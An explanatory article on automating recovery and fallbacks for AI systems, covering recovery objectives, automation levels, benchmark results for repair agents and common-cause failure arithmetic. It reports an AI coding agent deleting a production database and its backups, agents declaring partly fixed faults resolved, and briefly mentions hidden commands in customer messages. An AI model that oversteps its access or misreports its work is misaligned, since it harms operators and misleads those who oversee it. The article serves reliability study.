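# Automating fallback procedures for AI systems: when backups stay independent

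## What is a fallback for an AI system, and what does automating it involve?

A fallback for an AI system is whatever takes over the system's work, or restores the system, when it fails or its operator can no longer trust it. The system that normally does the work is called the primary. Its fallback might be another program, a set of stored files, employees with a spreadsheet, or a combination of these. "Backup" is the general word for any alternative kept ready.

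Organisations planned for such failures long before they had AI agents. In *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems*, a handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Swanson, Bowen and colleagues (2010) list the usual ways to restore a disrupted service: run it on other equipment, move it to another location, or do the work by hand for a while. They say that working by hand is typically acceptable only for short disruptions.

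Software can now carry out much of the fallback too. A program can switch from one system to another or restore lost files, and an AI agent (a program built around a language model, which chooses its own sequence of actions) can decide which of these to do. Automation saves time when delays are harmful. But it may also cause the fallback to fail along with the system it backs up, for instance if the agent in charge of recovery runs on the same model as the agent that failed.

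### The parts of a fallback

In an invented example, an online shop uses an AI agent to decide 6,000 refund claims a day. The agent reads the customer's message and the order history, then pays the claim, refuses it or asks for more evidence. The shop keeps in reserve a second AI model that can do the same job. It also has a rules-only mode, which is ordinary software that pays claims meeting a few simple conditions (a small sum, a parcel already scanned as returned) and holds all the others. Employees can also decide claims themselves through a staff queue. The shop copies its database of claims and payments every midnight.

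The second model and the rules-only mode are both standbys, meaning systems that can take over from the primary. Switching from the primary to a standby is called a failover, whether a person does it or it happens automatically. In a manual mode, people keep the work going by deciding and acting without the primary. The staff queue is a manual mode unless employees see only the agent's summaries of the claims, because they would then still depend on the primary.

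The midnight copy is a data backup. It restores an earlier good state and does nothing to decide the next claim. A standby has the opposite limitation: it can start deciding claims within seconds, but it leaves untouched the 400 bad refunds that the primary paid before the switch. (Restoring the database won't bring that money back either. It only corrects the shop's records.)

To find those 400 refunds, the shop needs a log, which is a record of what a system did and observed. Staff use the log to work out what happened and what they need to restore. They also need a runbook, which is a set of written steps for handling a known kind of failure. Either a person or software can carry out the steps.

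Swanson and colleagues define two targets that determine how good a fallback has to be. The recovery time objective is the longest a system can stay down before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery point objective is the point in time before the disruption to which the organisation can recover its data, so it reflects how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. Suppose claims reach the shop at a steady 250 an hour. With a recovery time objective of four hours, up to 1,000 claims may be waiting when service resumes. If the database fails at six in the evening and the only copy dates from midnight, the shop loses 18 hours of records, or 4,500 decisions, unless it can rebuild them from the log. A shop that can tolerate losing only an hour's decisions has to copy its data hourly.

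The time target also has to leave time for catching up. If the shop can manage for six hours without working refunds and needs two of those hours to re-enter lost decisions, the system has to be running again within four. Swanson and colleagues point out that shorter recovery times cost more, since a mirrored system is far more expensive than a tape backup. They advise planners to look for the point where the cost of recovery balances the cost of disruption.

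### Unavailable, wrong, or out of control

Which fallback the shop needs depends on how the primary has failed. In the simplest case, the primary is unavailable, for example because the model provider has an outage, a certificate has expired, or a machine has failed. Such failures are usually visible, and the decisions the agent made before it stopped are presumably sound. The shop has to keep claims moving, so it needs to switch quickly to a standby or a manual mode.

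The primary can also fail by making wrong decisions while it keeps running. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, an article for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance with contributions from the vendor Rubrik, describes AI systems that are available and responsive yet "quietly wrong", with no sign of a problem on a dashboard that only shows whether the system is up. Say the shop changes its returns policy and the agent misreads the new wording in 2% of claims. That comes to 120 wrong decisions a day, or 1,680 if two weeks pass before enough customers complain. A failover set to start when the agent stops responding won't start, because the agent is still responding. Last night's data backup won't help much, since it contains almost all of the wrong decisions. The shop needs a log detailed enough to show when the errors began, and a replacement that doesn't misread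 the policy in the same way.

It also needs a standard for noticing when the AI is failing. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, guidance for operators of industrial plant and other critical infrastructure, recommends setting performance and safety thresholds in advance, so that the operator goes back to a non-AI system when the AI's outputs fall below them. Leach argues that a system that comes back online has not recovered until someone has validated its behaviour, so he would set separate objectives for restoring service and restoring trust. The refund agent might be answering again in ten minutes but need three days of checking before the shop should let it pay anyone.

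The remaining possibility is that the primary is compromised or acting outside its instructions. An attacker may have stolen its credentials or hidden commands in a customer's message that the agent then obeys, or the agent may take unauthorised actions without any attacker. The shop then has to doubt everything the agent could reach, which may include the log and the data backups, and it has to cut off the agent's access before finding a replacement. Acting quickly can even do harm. *Design for Recovery*, a chapter by Joyner, McCune and colleagues in a Google book, warns that a premature clean-up may alert an intruder, and that going back to an older version of the software may reopen a security hole that the newer one had closed.

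Operators often won't know at first which of these situations they are in. According to the same chapter, automation without a safety check can make sudden, drastic changes that look like an attack. If refunds triple at three in the morning, the cause could be a bug, a thief, or a product recall that has led thousands of customers to request refunds. Joyner and colleagues advise against spending much time classifying borderline errors and would rather have engineers ready to recover from any of them. The shop may well have to choose a fallback before it knows the cause.

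### Five degrees of automation

"Automating the fallback" can mean quite different things. Take one recovery step, in which the shop takes refund decisions away from the agent and sends new claims to the rules-only mode. The shop could arrange this in five ways:

1. A written instruction. The runbook contains three steps: disable the agent's access to payments, change the routing of new claims, check that the next claim arrives in the right place. An employee notices the trouble, decides to act and carries out each step.
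2. A script started by a person. The employee still notices and decides, but then runs a single command, and software makes the changes in the same order every time.
3. An action proposed by software and approved by a person. A monitoring program detects that refunds are running at twice the normal rate and prepares the switch. Nothing changes until the duty manager approves it.
4. An action triggered by a fixed rule. If payments exceed a set sum per hour for ten minutes, the switch happens. Nobody approves it at the time, because people did their deciding when they wrote the rule.
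5. An action chosen by an AI agent. A recovery agent reads the logs, forms a theory of the fault and selects a remedy. It might switch to the rules-only mode, or bring in the second model, or undo yesterday's policy change and leave the refund agent running. If the remedy doesn't work, it tries another.

An employee who runs a script hands over only the typing. If the employee instead approves a response the system proposes, they also hand over noticing the fault and working out what to do, but keep a veto. A fixed rule removes the veto, but people can still read and debate the rule beforehand. When an agent chooses the response, nobody can read its decision beforehand, although people can still limit the actions available to it.

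Published scales divide automation into levels somewhat differently. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes how Google automates site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. Its scale goes from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an agent plans a whole series of repairs and adjusts the plan as it sees results. At L2 the system needs a person's approval before it acts, while at L3 it can act without approval in specific, well-defined scenarios. Because the levels depend on which functions the automation performs, a fixed rule and an agent acting within set bounds could both count as L3. It seems worth distinguishing the two for fallbacks, because only the agent needs a working AI model during recovery.

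The same system can have more than one degree of automation. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds first to production alerts, handles minor incidents alone but needs a person's approval for critical operations. A separate safety layer checks each action before it runs. If the layer finds a raised risk, it holds the action and sends it to an engineer, even if that action would normally need no approval. Engineers can also use an emergency control to pause every agent action in progress. It therefore makes more sense to assess how far an operator has automated each step than how automated its recovery is overall.

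Other classifications use different features. *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, an older chapter by Google, describes five stages of database failover: a manual procedure, a script in one engineer's home directory, a script that everyone shares, a script that ships with the database, and a database that fails over by itself. These stages differ mainly in who maintains the automation. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents in network and IT operations, starts with a read-only assistant and specifies the permitted tools, approval gates, and rollback and audit duties for each higher level.

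*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by what is left for the user to do. At the highest level, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise intervene. The paper lists what happens after someone presses the switch as one of the open questions for that level. At the shop, 250 claims an hour would keep arriving, and the fallback would determine what happens to them.

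### Three conditions

An operator turns to a fallback when an assumption about the primary system has proved false: that it is running, that its decisions are sound, or that it acts only on proper instructions. A fallback that rests on the same assumption will probably fail too. Automation makes this more likely because every degree of it adds something that must work when the fallback is needed. A script needs a machine to run on and a credential that the payment system accepts, a fixed rule needs accurate measurements, and a recovery agent needs a model provider that is up.

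The backup has to fail independently of the primary. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or defect disables both. If the shop rents both models from the same provider, one outage can disable both. Leach warns that a setup that looks diversified may still depend on a single model or cloud. A backup can also fail without a shared cause, for example because nobody has updated the prices in the rules-only mode for a year. Failure on demand is the broader term for any case in which a backup does not work when it is needed.

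The backup must not be under the same compromised authority as the primary. Authority is shared when one account, credential, administrator or update channel can change or destroy both. This often happens through the control plane, the part of a computing platform that creates machines and deletes storage, rather than the part that serves users. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the PocketOS founder's account that, in April 2026, one call from an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database and all its volume-level backups. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reports that the hosting company later recovered the data. One common precaution is break-glass access, an emergency way in that the operator keeps separate from normal accounts and tools and records whenever someone uses it.

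A fallback must also be intelligible, meaning that trained staff can understand it, check it and carry it out without help from the primary or another AI. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, calls for rehearsed runbooks that people can execute without the agent infrastructure. It also warns against keeping emergency procedures in systems that depend on that infrastructure, because nobody could open them during an outage. A drill, a planned exercise in which staff use the fallback, is one way to find such problems before an outage.

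Opinions differ on how much human skill to preserve for this purpose. Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to artificially preserve manual intervention skills that don't scale, and argue that engineers should design the limits within which agents act. The Australian Signals Directorate says that involving humans in decisions helps keep operators trained, which it considers critical in an emergency.

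A fallback can meet one of these conditions and miss another. The shop's rules-only mode contains no AI, so a fault in the agent's model won't disable it, and any employee can read its rules. But if the agent's account can edit those rules, an attacker who takes over the agent also controls the rules-only mode.

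## What does automating a recovery gain, and how well do AI agents do it?

Automating a recovery most obviously saves time. A service with a promised availability of 99.99% can be down for about 53 minutes a year, and one with 99.999% for about five. If the engineer on call needs fifteen minutes to wake up, log in and read the alerts, a single failure at night causes about three times the yearly downtime allowed at 99.999% before anyone has tried a repair. An operator that promises 99.999% therefore has to automate at least the first response.

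Automation would help the shop too, even with its looser targets. Suppose that at three in the morning, with 250 claims an hour still arriving, the refund agent starts paying every claim. If an employee needs 40 minutes to notice and switch to the rules-only mode, the agent will have paid about 167 claims unchecked. A fixed rule that checks the totals every minute and switches automatically would stop it after four or five claims, assuming the rule works.

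Software also carries out each step the same way every time. If a tired employee has a 1% chance of getting any one step of a runbook wrong, the chance of at least one mistake over ten steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. A script can contain a mistake too, but it will repeat that mistake at every recovery, which makes it fairly easy to find in a drill.

Some failures are too large for people to repair quickly by hand. If a certificate expires on 2,000 machines and replacing it takes three minutes, one employee faces 100 hours of work, whereas a script can update the machines in parallel. Other failures develop too fast for people to respond. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents that repair computing services, includes one such failure. The test sets a hotel-booking application to give up on internal requests after 50 milliseconds and retry them up to 30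 times, sends it 3,000 requests a second, and then briefly cuts its processor time. Requests time out, the retries add load, and the load causes more timeouts. In the worst case, retries could reach 90,000 a second within about two seconds, and the collapse continues after the processor shortage ends.

These arguments would justify a script or a fixed rule. The case for an AI agent is that a script handles only the failures someone foresaw. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* points out that much of the work in an incident is searching for evidence across several tools, and that important context sits in tickets, manuals and the notes programmers attach to their changes. A language model can read all of these, and an agent can query the tools faster than an engineer can. At three in the morning, often no engineer is available, so an agent that succeeds only two times in three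 might still be worth having, depending on what it damages when it fails.

### Finding the cause and fixing it

Clark and colleagues run test applications on a cluster, a group of machines that software manages as one, and introduce faults ranging from a wrong port number to a disk that returns read errors. The agent has half an hour for each of 90 problems. It can query measurements and logs and change the system's settings. It submits a written diagnosis, then repairs the service and declares that it has finished. A language model marks the diagnosis against nine yes-or-no questions, and the diagnosis passes if at least seven answers are yes. In a sample of 100 diagnoses, the model's verdict matched a human expert's 95 times. A program checks the repair by testing whether the fault has gone and the service is healthy.

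Over three runs per problem, Claude Code, a general coding agent running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.7% of runs. Stratus, an agent built for this kind of work, scored 54.8% with the same model and 27.4% with the weaker Kimi K2.5. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 53.3%. Every agent did worse when the researchers added brief, unrelated disturbances. The agents tended to focus on the first anomaly they found and stop looking for others.

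They also did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lack, such as hardware faults and failures with two interacting causes. Claude Code solved 28.2% of these and Codex 15.4%. These figures are rough, since Claude Code scored 48.7% on the same problems with the disturbances added, and that improvement is probably due to chance. But no agent solved the problem with the failing disk. In nine runs without disturbances, none of them suggested that the hardware might be defective. They blamed dropped connections, heavy use or poor error handling in the application.

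Agents made a successful repair in 68 to 89% of the cases they diagnosed correctly and 22 to 62% of those they diagnosed wrongly, depending on the agent and the disturbances. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate in both groups. It diagnosed 61.5% of cases correctly, so about 55% of its runs (0.615 × 0.892) ended in a repair after a correct diagnosis and about 24% (0.385 × 0.615) in a repair after a wrong one. Roughly three in ten of its successful repairs therefore followed a wrong diagnosis.

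Here, a diagnosis counts as "wrong" if the first one submitted was wrong. In some of these cases, the agent noticed that the fault persisted, formed a new theory and tried again. In others, it matched a familiar symptom to a remedy that happened to work.

A remedy found by matching symptoms is a weak basis for handling the next failure. In the retry problem and others like it, the cause is a bad setting combined with a limit on computing resources that leaves the service with little slack. The agents usually found the setting but almost never the limit. Sometimes they got the service working again by correcting the setting and restarting, which presumably left the limit in place to cause trouble in the next surge in demand. A wrong diagnosis can also mislead people later. If a disk fault is recorded as an application fault, whoever handles the next failure will start with the application,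 and nobody will replace the disk. Staff who don't know the real cause also can't tell whether a standby has the same defect.

Tests that stop at diagnosis don't measure how well agents carry out repairs. One such test is ITBench-AA, by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and IBM Research. In its 59 tasks, the agent gets recorded evidence and must identify what was at fault, with no running system to repair (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, *Incident-Arena*, 2026). Its publishers reported at its launch that the most capable models available scored below 50%, though newer models may have passed that mark. Even a high score would be weak evidence that an agent can make repairs. *Incident-Arena* cites a study by Qi and colleagues in which 39.5 to 62% of correctly diagnosed incidents still led to an invalid recovery action.

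### Knowing when a repair is finished

A service can look healthy a minute after a repair and fail again at the next restart. Fu and colleagues designed their own 20 tasks to catch this. The tasks use a team-chat service, an online shop and a business-management system, all under continuous traffic. The agent has an hour to make the repair. After it stops, fresh traffic runs for another three minutes, and response times and errors must stay within limits taken from a healthy system. The scoring program also restarts the affected service, or sets off the fault's trigger again, to see whether the repair lasts. It then checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. A trial must meet all of these conditions to pass.

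Ten models, each run at every available level of reasoning effort, made 3,000 attempts at 20 tasks and passed 38% of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 59% on average, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, the weakest, passed 26%. The paper gives the pass rate of the best single setting as 60%, 64.3% and 65% in different places. With so few tasks, the uncertainty is large, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%. More reasoning effort helped little. Among the eight models with five effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of an attempt more than doubled.

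The agents were fairly quick, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to reach their first correct action. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. Some agents stopped while a backlog was still clearing or damaged records were still in place. Others undid the fix by making further changes, such as raising a limit on database connections above its permitted maximum. In 595 attempts at tasks with several faults, the agents fixed only some of the faults, but they declared the task complete in 549 of those attempts.

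Fu and colleagues also gave an agent a database fault that it could not permanently repair, because a process outside its reach reintroduced the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as resolved after a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. An agent's own report of recovery may therefore be unreliable, so it seems sensible to have a separate program test the service for several minutes, and after a restart, before anyone accepts that it has recovered.

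There is little evidence on how well people would do in the same position. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios and the best automated method 17.9%. That suggests a wide gap, at least for specialists working on systems they know well. It doesn't show what an operator should do when no such specialist is available.

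### Several failures at once

An engineer on call usually starts from a stream of alerts, some of them irrelevant, and more than one thing may be broken. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reproduces these conditions by introducing about sixty faults over an hour. Around six are active at any time, and each lasts four to twelve minutes before the test removes it. The agent starts up every two minutes, reads the accumulated alerts and has 110 seconds to act.

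For each fault, an agent earns a third of a point if it groups the alerts correctly, another third if it also names the faulty component and cause, and the last third if it also repairs the fault in time. The total is scaled to 100 and halved if the agent attempts a forbidden action. An agent could therefore score 67 without repairing anything. The best of ten methods scored 41.3, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

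A fixed runbook with no AI came second, with 33.5, ahead of agents that chose each step themselves. Its table assigns one scripted action to each kind of alert, such as undoing the latest change when errors rise. The winning method also used fixed rules to group the alerts, and called a language model only once per round.

These results probably understate what AI agents can do. Tian and colleagues chose Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for their low cost, and neither was among the most capable models. The faults were also short-lived, and the median successful repair took 7 to 13 minutes, depending on the method, so many other repairs would have come too late to count. In shorter runs where faults stayed active until the end, a simple agent repaired half of them when there were five and 18% when there were ten. These runs differed in other ways too, but they are consistent with agents struggling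 as failures accumulate, which is also when people most need help.

Tian and colleagues compared each method with a run in which nobody intervened. Users experienced 23% less failed or slow traffic with the best method, 11% more with the fixed runbook, and 50% more with one AI method. Each figure averages only three runs, so part of the spread may be chance. Still, a recovery system can apparently identify many faults and leave users worse off than if it had done nothing.

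### Weighing recovery against damage

An operator therefore needs to know more than the recovery rate, which is the share of trials in which the service returns to health. The collateral damage rate is the share of previously unaffected services that get worse after the repair. Rollback success is the share of actions the system manages to undo when a health check fails. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) report all three in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* for GuardedAct, their set of checks between a language model and a live service.

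GuardedAct makes the model choose among five typed actions, each with a named target: restart a service, drain it (send it no new work), shift its traffic elsewhere, limit its rate of requests, or restore an earlier configuration. The model can still choose badly, but it can't delete a database, for example, because it can't write arbitrary commands.

Each proposed action then runs in a sandbox, which here means a simulated copy of the service made of simple stand-ins for its components. The sandbox replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. GuardedAct uses the result to estimate the blast radius, B. For every service within three links of the target, it multiplies the service's traffic weight by the fraction of the simulated time that the service spends degraded, and adds up the products. It combines B with a score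 r for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

B_max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the same incident. An action runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise a person has to approve it. A restart has an r of 0.10, so at half the maximum blast radius its confidence is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 and it needs approval. Restoring a configuration has an r of 0.90, so at the same blast radius its confidence is 0.95 and it runs automatically.

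Because B_max depends on what else the model proposes, the formula can let a risky action run automatically when the model also proposes something worse. Shifting traffic, for example, has an r of 0.30. If it is the only proposal, its blast radius is also the maximum, so its confidence is 0.30 and it goes to a person. If the model also proposes a restart with a blast radius 2.5 times as large, the confidence of the same traffic shift rises to 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, and it runs automatically.

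Cai and colleagues introduced each of five kinds of fault into a test social network 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a language model acting directly, a runbook that assigns a fixed action to each kind of fault, and a model restricted to typed actions without the sandbox.

| Method | Recovery rate | Collateral damage | Rollback success | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model acting directly | 64% | 25.6% | 55% | 0% |
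| Fixed rules | 66% | 19.8% | 62% | 0% |
| Typed actions, no sandbox | 78% | 14.2% | 70% | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 90% | 35% |

To see how the first two measures trade off, suppose that one of the shop's services fails while ten others are healthy. A language model acting directly restores the broken service 64% of the time and degrades an average of 2.56 of the others (25.6% of ten). The repair is therefore worth attempting only if the broken service matters at least as much as 2.56 / 0.64 = 4 healthy ones. With fixed rules, it has to matter at least as much as three. With GuardedAct, it has to matter only about 0.6 times as much as one healthy service (0.52 / 0.874), so even a fairly unimportant service would be worth attempting to repair.

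This calculation assumes that the ten services matter equally, that the damage lasts as long as the original fault would have, and that the fault won't spread if the shop leaves it alone. Repair is more attractive if good rollback shortens the damage or if the fault is spreading. But the calculation shows why the decision to repair depends on the service. Refund claims can wait until morning, so the shop would be foolish to let an unchecked model repair the refund system overnight and risk breaking the checkout. If the checkout has failed, most of the other services are of little use, so even a clumsy repair may be worth trying.

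GuardedAct's advantage over the other methods came partly from human review, since it sent 35% of its actions to a person and they sent none. Operators can change that share by moving the confidence threshold. At 0.3, people reviewed 5% of actions, recovery was 94% and harm was 12%. At 0.9, people reviewed 80%, recovery fell to 65% and harm fell to below 2%. The GuardedAct tests also gave every method an adequate diagnosis, which the agents in the SREGym tests often lacked. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that an action aimed at the wrong service could look safe in the sandbox and run automatically.

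### When the failure reaches the agent

In all of these tests the agent has a working model, a connection to it and mostly accurate information about the service, any of which a real failure may take away. Tian and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code outside the failing cluster, and their configuration faults didn't change the monitoring settings. Fu and colleagues started timing only when the cluster was ready, and reran attempts that failed because of the testing infrastructure. These choices are reasonable for measuring an agent's skill, but they exclude the failures that would matter most to an operator who depends on the agent. One SREGym problem does disable a monitoring component alongside the main fault, but it tests whether the agent prioritizes the fault that affects users. The tests also rely on the logs being genuine, which an operator can't do if an attacker has had access to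 them.

Fu and colleagues found some evidence on this point by accident. Models occasionally refused their repair tasks because of providers' safeguards against hacking. Repeating the request usually worked, and the researchers counted an attempt as a failure after three failed retries. More than a third of Muse Spark 1.3's failures were attempts it never finished, which the researchers attributed to limits at its provider. A shop that met either problem during an outage would need another way to recover.

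The services in these tests are also ordinary software, and the scores are based mainly on errors, response times and settings. A refund agent that misreads the returns policy could pass such checks, so high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an agent could restore another AI system whose decisions have gone wrong.

In *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026), the AI agent that causes an incident also handles the recovery. After each action, the agent checks the result against written rules, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If it finds a breach, it repairs the damage, abandons the task and writes a new rule to block similar plans. Detection, repair and prevention each succeeded more than 90% of the time across three types of agent. The response is quick because it begins straight after the harmful action, but it depends on the agent recognising its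 own mistake and continuing to follow its instructions. If the model's provider goes down, or an attacker gains control of the agent, the operator loses both the agent and the ability to recover through it.

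## What makes a backup fail together with the system it backs up?

Suppose the shop's refund agent is down 1% of the time, and the shop rents a second model that is down 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that one system is no more likely to be down when the other is, the shop would be without both 0.05% of the time (1% × 5%), or about four hours a year. But if both models run in the same cloud, or rely on the same software to read claims, their failures are not independent, and the shop could easily be without both for ten times as long.

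### The arithmetic of joint failure

Let A be 1 in any hour when the primary is down and 0 in any other hour, and let B do the same for the backup. Their product is 1 only when both are down, so the average of that product is the probability that both fail. If p₁ and p₂ are the separate failure probabilities, the covariance of A and B is the amount by which joint failure exceeds the independent figure:

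cov(A, B) = P(both fail) − p₁p₂

Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of A and B gives the correlation, r. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), a review of research on using one program to back up another, gives the covariance form of this equation for any pair of programs.

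For the shop, the square root is about 0.0217. With r = 0.2, the probability of joint failure is 0.0005 + 0.0043 = 0.0048, nearly ten times what it would be if the failures were independent. The shop mainly needs to know how likely the backup is to fail once the primary has failed. This is the joint probability divided by p₁, and it rises from 5% to about 48%.

| Correlation r | Hours a year with both down | Chance that the backup is down when the primary is |
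|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5% |
| 0.02 | 8 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 23 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 42 | 48% |
| 0.44 | 88 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.2 is higher than it sounds, because r can't exceed 0.44 here. The limit exists because the two systems can't be down together more often than the primary is down, and it depends on both failure rates. If the primary were down only 0.1% of the time, r couldn't exceed 0.14. An operator choosing between backups should therefore compare how likely each one is to fail once the primary has failed, instead of comparing r.

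Ordinary checks won't reveal the problem. With r = 0.2, the backup is down in 4.6% of the hours when the primary is working. A team that tests its backup model every Monday, while everything else is running normally, will conclude that it works about 95% of the time, even though it fails in about half of real emergencies.

Correlation matters more as an operator adds safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm, and suppose that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens once in ten. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them share failure conditions. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique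 with unusual weaknesses to a more dependable one with the usual weaknesses. By the same reasoning, a staff queue that is unusable 10% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the agent, is a much better backup for the shop than a second model that is down only 5% of the time but whose failures have a correlation of 0.2 with the agent's.

### The share of failures with a common cause

Engineers often use a simpler model for a pair of identical components, such as two pumps or two copies of a server. In the beta-factor model, β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause and so disable its twin as well. Suppose each component fails with probability p = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The common-cause part is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the part that affects each component separately is 0.009. Both fail with probability

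βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011

which is about 11 times the 0.0001 that independence would give. (For identical components, β is almost the same number as r. Here r would be 0.099.)

Nearly all of the joint risk comes from the first term, which adding more copies does not reduce. If failures were independent, a third copy would cut the risk from one in 10,000 to one in a million. In the beta-factor model, it cuts the risk by only 7%, from 0.00108 to 0.0010. Halving β instead cuts it by about 45%. An operator who already has one standby should therefore probably spend money on separating the two systems before adding a third.

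This advice depends on knowing β, which is hard to measure because common-cause failures are rare. Rahimi and Rausand (2013), in *Monitoring human and organizational factors influencing common-cause failures of safety-instrumented system*, say that the beta-factor model is the most common for automatic safety systems in process plants, and that designers set β by answering a list of questions. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, used operating experience to develop beta factors and a checklist for each type of equipment in Norway's petroleum industry. Rowlands and El-Shanawany, in *UK Experience of Developing Alpha Factors for Use in Nuclear PRA Models*, say that analysts normally use beta factors for Britain's gas-cooled reactors too, and set them with a procedure called the Unified Partial Method.

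US nuclear analysts mostly use more detailed models, including one with a separate "alpha factor" for the chance that a failure disables exactly two components in a group, exactly three, and so on. Idaho National Laboratory estimates these factors from a database of plant failures it maintains for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the values depend heavily on the equipment and the cause. For one kind of pump failure, about 1.1% of all events disabled two pumps, compared with 3.5% of events with an environmental cause, such as heat or debris. In a pair of pumps, 1.1% of events corresponds to a β of about 2%, because each of those events counts as two failures.

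Even this database has fewer recent failures to work with. It contains 164 common-cause events for 1997 to 2001 but only 13 for 2017 to 2020, and Ma and colleagues expect estimation to become steadily harder. A shop could probably learn very little about β from its own refund system, which may have failed only five times and has since changed its model, its prompts and half its software. If the shop uses β = 0.1 in a calculation, it should treat the number as a guess and check whether its decision would change at 0.02 or 0.4.

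### Programs written separately

Duplicate hardware is useful because physical parts wear out at different times, but a design fault is in every copy from the start. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that the success of duplicate hardware therefore doesn't automatically carry over to software. In the 1970s, researchers proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and the system uses the majority answer. They hoped that teams working independently would make different mistakes.

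In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students weren't allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each student got a different set so that the tests wouldn't filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

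The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and only four failed in more than one in a thousand cases. Based on their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, too many to plausibly be chance, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

Suppose an operator had chosen version 8, from Virginia, as its primary and version 20, from Irvine, as its backup. Version 8 failed 323 times in a million. Version 20 failed 936 times, or less than 0.1% of the time, so if their failures had been independent, it would probably have handled all 323 of version 8's failures correctly. Instead, it failed on every one. Version 22 was the least reliable of the 27, with 9,656 failures, but it failed on only 36 of those 323 cases. It would have been a much better backup for version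 8 than version 20, even though version 20 was ten times as reliable.

An early analysis found that every common fault affected programs from both universities, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain these results. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification. Other competent people might well have the same gaps.

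Most of the students in the experiment had little professional experience, and the longest program had only about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications, and they didn't conclude that separate versions are useless. Littlewood and colleagues report that when the researchers combined the programs into groups of three that decided by majority, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, though, were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

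### Inputs that are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already offered a theory that explains such results. It considers all the programs that programmers might write to a given specification. For each input x, it defines θ(x) as the proportion of those programs that would fail on x, so a high θ(x) means that most programmers would get that input wrong.

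Suppose an operator picks two programs from this population at random, with no contact between their authors. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the system will meet, this gives:

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over inputs, and Var the variance. An engineer who assumed independence would get (E[θ])², and the variance can only add to that. The programs fail independently only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard, and that never happens in practice.

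The shop's claims illustrate how large the extra term can be. Suppose every program decides 98% of claims correctly, but the other 2% involve something awkward, such as a gift card used to pay for half of an order, and half of all programs get each of these wrong. Each program is then wrong on 1% of claims. If their errors were independent, two separately written programs would both be wrong on 0.01% of claims. They are in fact both wrong on 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.5%, or 50 times as many. When one program gets a claim wrong, the other does too half the time.

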